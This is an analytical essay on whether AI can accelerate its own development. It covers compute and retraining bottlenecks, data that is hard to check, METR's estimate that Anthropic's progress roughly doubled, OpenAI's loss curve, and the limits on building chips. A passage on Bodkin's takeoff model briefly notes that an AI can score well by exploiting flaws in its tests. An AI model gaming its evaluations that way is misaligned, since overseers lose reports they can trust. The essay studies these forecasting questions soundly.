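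People who doubt the bottleneck reply that AI could learn more from smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth the size of a frontier model reliably predicts full-size results, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving raises the pace only once. To sustain acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small experiments.

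AI might also choose better experiments. Cunningham (2025) argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that how much this helps depends on whether the quality of ideas follows a pattern. If each idea's quality is an independent random draw, thinking doesn't help and the pace depends entirely on testing. If there is a pattern, a clever researcher can infer from a few tests where to look next, and AI could help a great deal.

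More efficient code lets the same chips do more work, but the gains so far are modest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, made a key part of the training software for Google's Gemini models 23% faster. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut training time by 1%.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

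*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods made the main training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older design for processing text. Even with generous allowances for methods the researchers couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

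Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better rule, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

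If compute stops growing, developers lose the part of this progress that came from applying old discoveries on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who keeps training bigger models of one modern design. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary transformers, because the design has the same twofold advantage over them at every size. An estimate of r that counts the 63% as the product of new research is too high for a world with fixed compute.

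Freezing compute at today's scale would still leave room for large gains. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny training run, the methods of that decade may have raised efficiency only 20-fold. But a developer with 2023's compute from the start would have got the whole 3,360-fold gain without buying more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly argues that, if progress depends on scale, a new method can improve capabilities much more for a developer with a large fixed budget than for one with a small budget.

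The harder problem may be finding such methods. In small experiments they can look unremarkable, or even worse than the methods they should replace, so finding them takes large experiments, which the compute bottleneck also limits. Progress would also be uneven, with long waits between changes as important as the transformer. AI might shorten those waits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since several of its ingredients were already known.

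Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the 352-fold figure extends a trend far beyond the sizes they tested. They also leave out reinforcement learning and every method invented after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same dependence on scale in historical data and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison seems to be better evidence about the transformer, but it doesn't help much in predicting what AI researchers will discover next.

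*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and models progress as strictly proportional to growth in compute. It measures progress by time horizon, the longest task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Under this rule, if OpenAI's compute grows half as fast as before, its models' time horizon also grows half as fast, and if compute stops growing, so does the time horizon. The rule is based on years when people did nearly all the research, so it can't show whether progress would still depend on compute in this way with a much larger AI workforce.

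### Training runs take calendar time

Each cycle of the software loop includes training the next AI, which takes about three months for a leading model. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, calculates how much this would slow the loop. It starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software must double about five times before the pace of improvement doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A developer can use one more doubling of efficiency to achieve this, by training an equally capable model with half the compute. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

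That calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also simulates a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs still take months and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The simulation ends when efficiency reaches infinity.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
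|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining adds between two and nineteen months in these cases. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion in under ten months unlikely if the first training run takes 100 days. It becomes more plausible if runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or if developers can substantially improve finished models without retraining them.

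Shortening a training run requires using more chips at once or doing fewer operations in total. If training can't be split among more chips, retraining could slow the loop much more than the table suggests. But only an extreme version of this problem could turn a three-year takeoff into a thirty-year one.

### Data and work that is hard to check

AI progress could speed up only in programming, mathematics and optimisation, because a computer can often check answers in these fields within seconds. For example, it can run tests on a program or use proof-checking software on a proof. AI can therefore practise on millions of problems, including ones it writes itself, and train on the solutions that work. Within these fields, the loop needs almost nothing from outside except compute.

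Much other work gives slow or unreliable feedback. A drug trial takes years, a hiring decision may look good for months before it goes wrong, and a persuasive business plan can fool the person grading it. Adding AI researchers doesn't make patients recover sooner, so AI may improve at such work only as fast as real-world results come in.

Developers are trying to turn more of this work into tasks a computer can mark. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire experts to build simulated workplaces, such as the spreadsheets and documents behind a cross-border company buyout, with criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these simulations. The blogger estimates that the industry is worth $10 billion and says AI agents have begun to speed up its work, for instance by interviewing the experts. This will probably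 produce very capable AI with uneven abilities, strongest where there is good practice material.

Sceptics object that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought takes this objection seriously but doubts that the need for data would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. Current learning methods need that many examples, but the software loop might improve those methods. People learn new jobs from far fewer examples, so better methods are possible, though nobody knows how soon AI research would find them.

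Whether AI research itself is easy to check matters even more, because the software loop depends on that research. Patel argues that it is largely easy to check, since AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works and seldom need a theory of why. That resembles the mathematics AI already excels at. Toby Ord has objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

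An AI model may score better on a company's own measurements without becoming more useful. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) models AI research around this difficulty, in three steps. Researchers find an improvement in small experiments, apply it at full scale, and then see whether it has real value outside the laboratory. AI can practise judging which improvements will survive the move to full scale, because the large run shows whether the guess was right. Judging real value is harder to practise, because the result comes late and a model can score well by exploiting flaws in the test.

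Bodkin's model derives from the AI Futures Project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). In both, AI's research judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In Bodkin's main scenario, judgement about real value improves by only half a standard deviation for the same progress, and AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029. If judgement about real value improves as fast as the rest, such AI arrives in June 2027.

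A sixfold difference in learning rate adds only twenty months because the model assumes that learning depends on research progress rather than calendar time. When AI research runs ten times as fast, judgement about real value also improves ten times as fast. This assumption may be too generous. Tom Reed, whom Bodkin quotes, argues that the data for superintelligence in most fields outside coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If judgement improved by half a standard deviation per calendar year, a gain of three standard deviations would take six years, however fast the rest of AI research moved.

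People may also keep doing some of the research because nobody can define it well enough to delegate. In a September 2026 note, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicted that companies would hand AI every task they could specify, while people kept the vaguer work that connects the tasks. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but teams deliver products only moderately faster. If a tenth of the research still takes people as long as it does now, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold.

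Running more copies of the same AI won't raise that ceiling, but making the AI more capable might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these effects separately, with greater capability reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. If that share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Narayanan's bottleneck therefore lasts only if AI can never do some part of the work, however capable it becomes.

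### Whether the early gains are the easy ones

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. A robot picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, which people still have to pick. If h is the share of possible improvements within an AI agent's reach, the share still left to find is:

h × e^(−a − b) + (1 − h) × e^(−a)

Here a is the amount of human searching multiplied by how quickly humans find things, and b is the same product for AI. More AI searching shrinks only the part that AI can search.

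Suppose human researchers find 10% of the remaining improvements each quarter, and a new AI agent can find 30% of what is left. The agent soon finds its 30%, which would have taken the humans about ten months. After that, the humans go back to finding 10% of the remaining improvements each quarter. The agent has moved progress forward by about ten months without making it permanently faster. Each stronger agent brings another jump, and frequent releases can make the jumps look like smooth progress.

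In this model, the loop sustains itself only if there are many improvements just beyond the agent's current reach. Each gain in reach must make enough new improvements available to raise the next agent's reach by at least as much. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition in time horizons, where progress keeps accelerating if doubling one generation's time horizon leads, without human help, to more than a doubling in the next.

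Cunningham and Shetty's evidence from early 2026 shows agents finding real but shallow improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two changes from AI systems saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty judged that an agent could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem, but running it again would not add the same amount.

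Since then, AI has become able to solve much harder problems, at least in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the problems Paul Erdős posed and that some six hundred remained. By November, Patel could cite hundreds of important results and the Navier–Stokes solution, which took AI 88 hours. These results make it hard to argue that agents will keep solving only the easiest problems, but they don't show how many harder improvements to AI itself remain to be found.

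The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that keeping up the pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary merely to prevent a slowdown. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

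Naam's figure is at the pessimistic end of the plausible range. With Cunningham and colleagues' earlier numbers, a fourfold gain in research productivity gives the loop a strength of 0.56, so it would need to be 1.8 times stronger to reach 1. If the true gain is only 1.4-fold, the lowest figure from METR's survey, the strength falls to 0.14, and the loop would need to be seven times stronger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI now helps researchers, which can change within months.

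In September, Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. Since then, Lifland and colleagues have reported METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. That weakens this part of Naam's case, although the doubled pace could still be the kind of temporary jump Cunningham and Shetty describe. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to be strongly superhuman before long even without one.

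### Delays of months and delays of decades

Retraining is the limit most likely to delay the software loop by only months. If leading developers cut their main training runs from three months to one, or get more of their gains from improving finished models, that delay will shrink. If runs stay long despite large gains in efficiency, that would suggest that training is hard to split among chips.

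A shortage of compute for experiments could delay takeoff by years. In the worst case, AI progress would follow the growth of chip supply. Bodkin assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year, which would make it a thousand times larger in less than seven years. If it doubled every five years, the same growth would take fifty years. Companies could measure the effect of the shortage by giving randomly chosen research teams much more AI labour but no extra chips. If those teams made no more progress than the others, σ would be close to zero, meaning that AI labour could barely substitute for compute. Testing new methods at several sizes would show whether their benefits also depend on scale.

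Running out of easy improvements could add decades if r falls well below 1, as in the earlier example where ten doublings took 18 years. An AI company could test for this by having each new generation of agents improve the same training code, without human help, until they found no more improvements. Gains that shrank from one generation to the next would be evidence of a fizzle, and growing gains would be evidence against it.

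Estimates vary most for work that is hard to check, from Bodkin's twenty months to decades if AI needs slow experience in each profession. AI's performance in fields where it has had little practice would be a useful sign. If AI that improves at programming and mathematics also improves at medical judgement and management, the narrow software loop can drive broad progress. Broad progress will have to wait for experience in each field if the gap between programming and mathematics and other work keeps widening.

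## Whether AI progress has already sped up

Progress at one leading company has probably sped up since late 2025, and AI is probably part of the reason. In November 2026, after an inside look at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Later that month OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, and METR calculated that the trend had become seven times steeper. The two figures measure different things at different companies, and the OpenAI figure has a good explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research.

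### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. It published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

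The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report matching figures:

| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
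| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before. METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

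METR suggests two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the lower figure weaker evidence about Anthropic. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach full marks. METR's own tests of public models have the same problem. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

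Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could also fit a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, instead of a straight line that has become steeper. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the single-jump explanation.

It also remains possible that there was both a one-time jump and a lasting increase in pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, whose slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, progress ran at perhaps 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, suggests that the model may have used more compute than the trend would predict, so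 progress could slow again with later models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay points out that METR may mean only the steeper slope, not a jump.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, and if it is 1.4 times the old one, to about 1.3 times.

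The 80% figure is much less certain than the benchmark trend. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on the question and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thinks other factors contributed to the first gains in late 2025. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

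Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not have settled the question anyway.

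METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. It further disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Benzinga (2026) reported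 that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the public assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In its separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its November stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at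 METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

### OpenAI's loss record

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score these predictions. The score, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

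*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. The last column here converts them into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

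| Model | Loss | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new rate if it lasts.

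Some of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so a better model could show no improvement and the early trend would look too flat. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

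A more serious objection is that the data can be explained without AIs doing research. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and could apply improvements that people had already found, using chips it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that there were five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for the usual three- or four-month training run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the one against which others should be judged.

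The multiple of seven is large partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years since OpenAI released GPT-4, and the 2026 pace is less than four times that. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow towards its long-run average once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and chips, whereas it should stay fast if AI is speeding up the research. The next two or three models may be enough to tell which explanation is right.

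Loss also leaves out much of what makes AI useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems, write code and work as agents, and none of this affects the loss of the original model. OpenAI's products improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 while the loss of its base models barely changed. So a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean AI in general is improving seven times as fast. The sevenfold figure also isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.9, which measures finished models at another company.

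On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, companies use different tokens and test texts, so the levels on the two curves can't be compared. The slopes within each company are more informative.

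AI progress has accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At about the same time, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown about tenfold a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute, because developers can't keep raising that share. A new source of improvement can therefore speed up progress for a year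 or two and then run out.

### Code, surveys and trials

Anthropic has published more direct signs of AI's contribution to its work. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Anthropic cautions that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality.

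Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the figure implies about research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so writing eight times as much code increases research output by less than eightfold. Suppose coding makes up a third of the work, and output follows the standard formula that raises each input to the power of its share. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa concludes that under every model he considered, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. This conclusion holds only if each new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful when AI can produce long programs so easily. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

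Tom's Hardware reports other results from the same Anthropic publication. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. These figures show AI getting much better at research engineering, but not how much of that ability carries over to the company's real training runs, whose code skilled engineers have already optimised. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the figures, which the company released days after it filed to go public.

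People's estimates of their own productivity have risen even faster than these measures. According to the LessWrong user wunan, one Anthropic system card, a document that accompanies a new model, gave a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. The company reported a gain of about 4x for Mythos Preview. By October 2026, some employees gave figures as high as 12x in informal polls on the office messaging system. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

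A fourfold productivity gain can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a demanding interpretation, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, at everything from meetings to writing. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely, but would expect advanced AI much sooner if it were real.

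In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported a median speed-up of 3 times from AI but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise much more than value because people often use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

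METR has good reason to distrust such answers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 2025 trial in which METR randomly decided for each task whether experienced developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial's tools are now long out of date, so it is poor evidence about how much AI helps today, but it showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

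Later results in METR's February 2026 progress report point towards a real speed-up for developers who use AI. By then, trials measuring this speed-up had become harder to run because many developers did not want to do some of their tasks without AI. If developers keep those tasks out of a trial, it misses the cases where AI helps most and underestimates the gain.

Surveys are also unreliable as evidence that a company's AI is not accelerating research. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since.

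Counts of discoveries don't depend on people's impressions of their own work. In an August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But such counts are better evidence of what AI can do for those fields than of how fast AI itself is improving. A new model might work through a backlog of old mathematics problems in a few months, producing a burst of results even if the next model took as long to develop as the last.

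### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

If every researcher produced twice as much, AI progress would be much less than twice as fast, because it also depends on compute for training and experiments. Cotra starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled and works out how much more productive researchers would have to be to explain it.

If software and compute have each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If researchers and experimental compute contribute equally to software progress, the speed of that progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' productivity, so researchers must be nine times as productive to triple it. The same assumptions give the following results for smaller and larger gains.

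| Researchers' productivity | Pace of software progress | Pace of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times as productive at the start of a period of doubled progress, a range that allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. After several months they would need to be even more productive, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is 10 times. This would be like each researcher getting ten days of work done every day, which would help more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

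That figure is close to the highest estimates from Anthropic's staff, and Cotra finds the match somewhat encouraging. But METR's lower estimates imply a much smaller gain. If we ignore the fact that easy improvements get used up, the 1.7-fold pace that AI alone would explain requires researchers to be about six times as productive, and the 1.3-fold pace requires them to be less than three times as productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported earlier in 2026 lies between these. The benchmark trend therefore makes a gain of several times believable, but it can't distinguish a threefold gain from a tenfold one.

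METR's result is also relevant to whether a shortage of compute for experiments is already holding research back. If researchers and compute have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, extra research labour can at most double research effort. Overall AI progress could then reach at most 1.5 times its old pace, however productive the researchers became. A true doubling caused mostly by AI would be evidence against a bottleneck that severe, but an acceleration of 1.4 times would be compatible with it.

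### Whether the acceleration will continue

A doubled pace of AI progress could be the start of an explosion, a one-time gain that lasts, or a gain that soon fades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts all three as cases of AI improving itself. They look the same after one year. Suppose AI makes two years of progress, measured at the old pace, in the first year. After three years, the total is six years of progress if the pace stays doubled, fourteen if it doubles again each year, and four and a half if it falls to 1.5 times the old pace in the second year and returns to normal in the third.

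Cotra considers it reasonable to expect AI to speed researchers up more and more as it improves, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. The finding also covers only one year, and some of the limits that matter most to a thirty-year forecast, such as the need to build up experience slowly in each profession, might not affect well-specified benchmark tasks at all.

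Several inputs that helped AI progress in 2026 can't keep growing as fast for long. According to dprkay, the OpenAI researchers who use AI most doubled their spending on it in about five weeks during the summer, to $7,500 a day each at list prices. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings. The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again. Cheaper AI could let researchers keep increasing their use, and better methods might make up for the limit on reinforcement learning's share of compute.

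AI's contribution would have to grow just to keep progress at double its earlier pace, because the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than before while the human workforce and the supply of chips grow at roughly their old rates. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at the present rate through 2027, AI will probably be helping the company's researchers considerably more than it does now.

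Even that would fall short of self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration sustains itself only if each index point of capability adds more than about 15% to research productivity. METR's public figures give the change in pace over a year but not how much each point adds. Anthropic is also still adding staff and chips, so even a further rise in the pace would only partly answer the question. The rise would have to be large to be visible, because the estimate for the past year could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8.

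## How fast chips, power, factories and robots can be built

A developer can copy a better AI onto existing chips in an afternoon, but a better battery design has no effect until people or machines have mined the lithium, built a factory and assembled the cells. Software can get more out of existing equipment, for example by running machines for longer hours or wasting less material, but those gains are limited. Beyond them, AI can change the physical world only as fast as somebody builds new chips, power plants, factories and robots.

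Doubling time is a useful measure of how fast industry can grow. Suppose that transforming the economy requires 32 times as many robots as exist when human-level AI arrives, which is five doublings. That would take about three years if each doubling took seven months, or thirty years if each took six years. AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and China's electricity generation doubled about every six years between 2000 and 2010. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over which of these rates heavy industry could reach with human-level AI running it.

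### Chips

The seven-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But growth has slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If additions keep growing at this rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, so nine months is the better guide to the next few years. Five doublings would then take three years and nine months.

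Most of the growth in AI computing power comes from higher spending. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 103% on a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the computation a dollar buys doubles only about every two and a half years, a gain of roughly 32% a year. If spending doubles in a year and each dollar buys 1.32 times as much computation, total computation grows about 2.6-fold, close to the rate Epoch AI observes.

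Spending can't double every year for long. Five more doublings would take Nvidia's revenue to about $15 trillion a year, roughly half of what the United States now produces. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five big cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to keep building, but lenders will eventually want to see AI earn the money back.

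AI chip production has also expanded into capacity that chipmakers built for other customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors. They used only about 12% of advanced logic production, which makes the processors themselves. Using the rest for AI would allow about three more doublings of AI processor output without a new factory. The spare capacity may be smaller in practice. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a shortage of advanced wafers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips.

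Once spare capacity is used up, growth depends on new factories. A study cited by the market research firm TrendForce found that 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to get from groundbreaking to production, with averages of 584 days in Japan and 736 in the United States. The construction firm Exyte estimates 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and builders don't work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the total time from first concept to volume production at five years.

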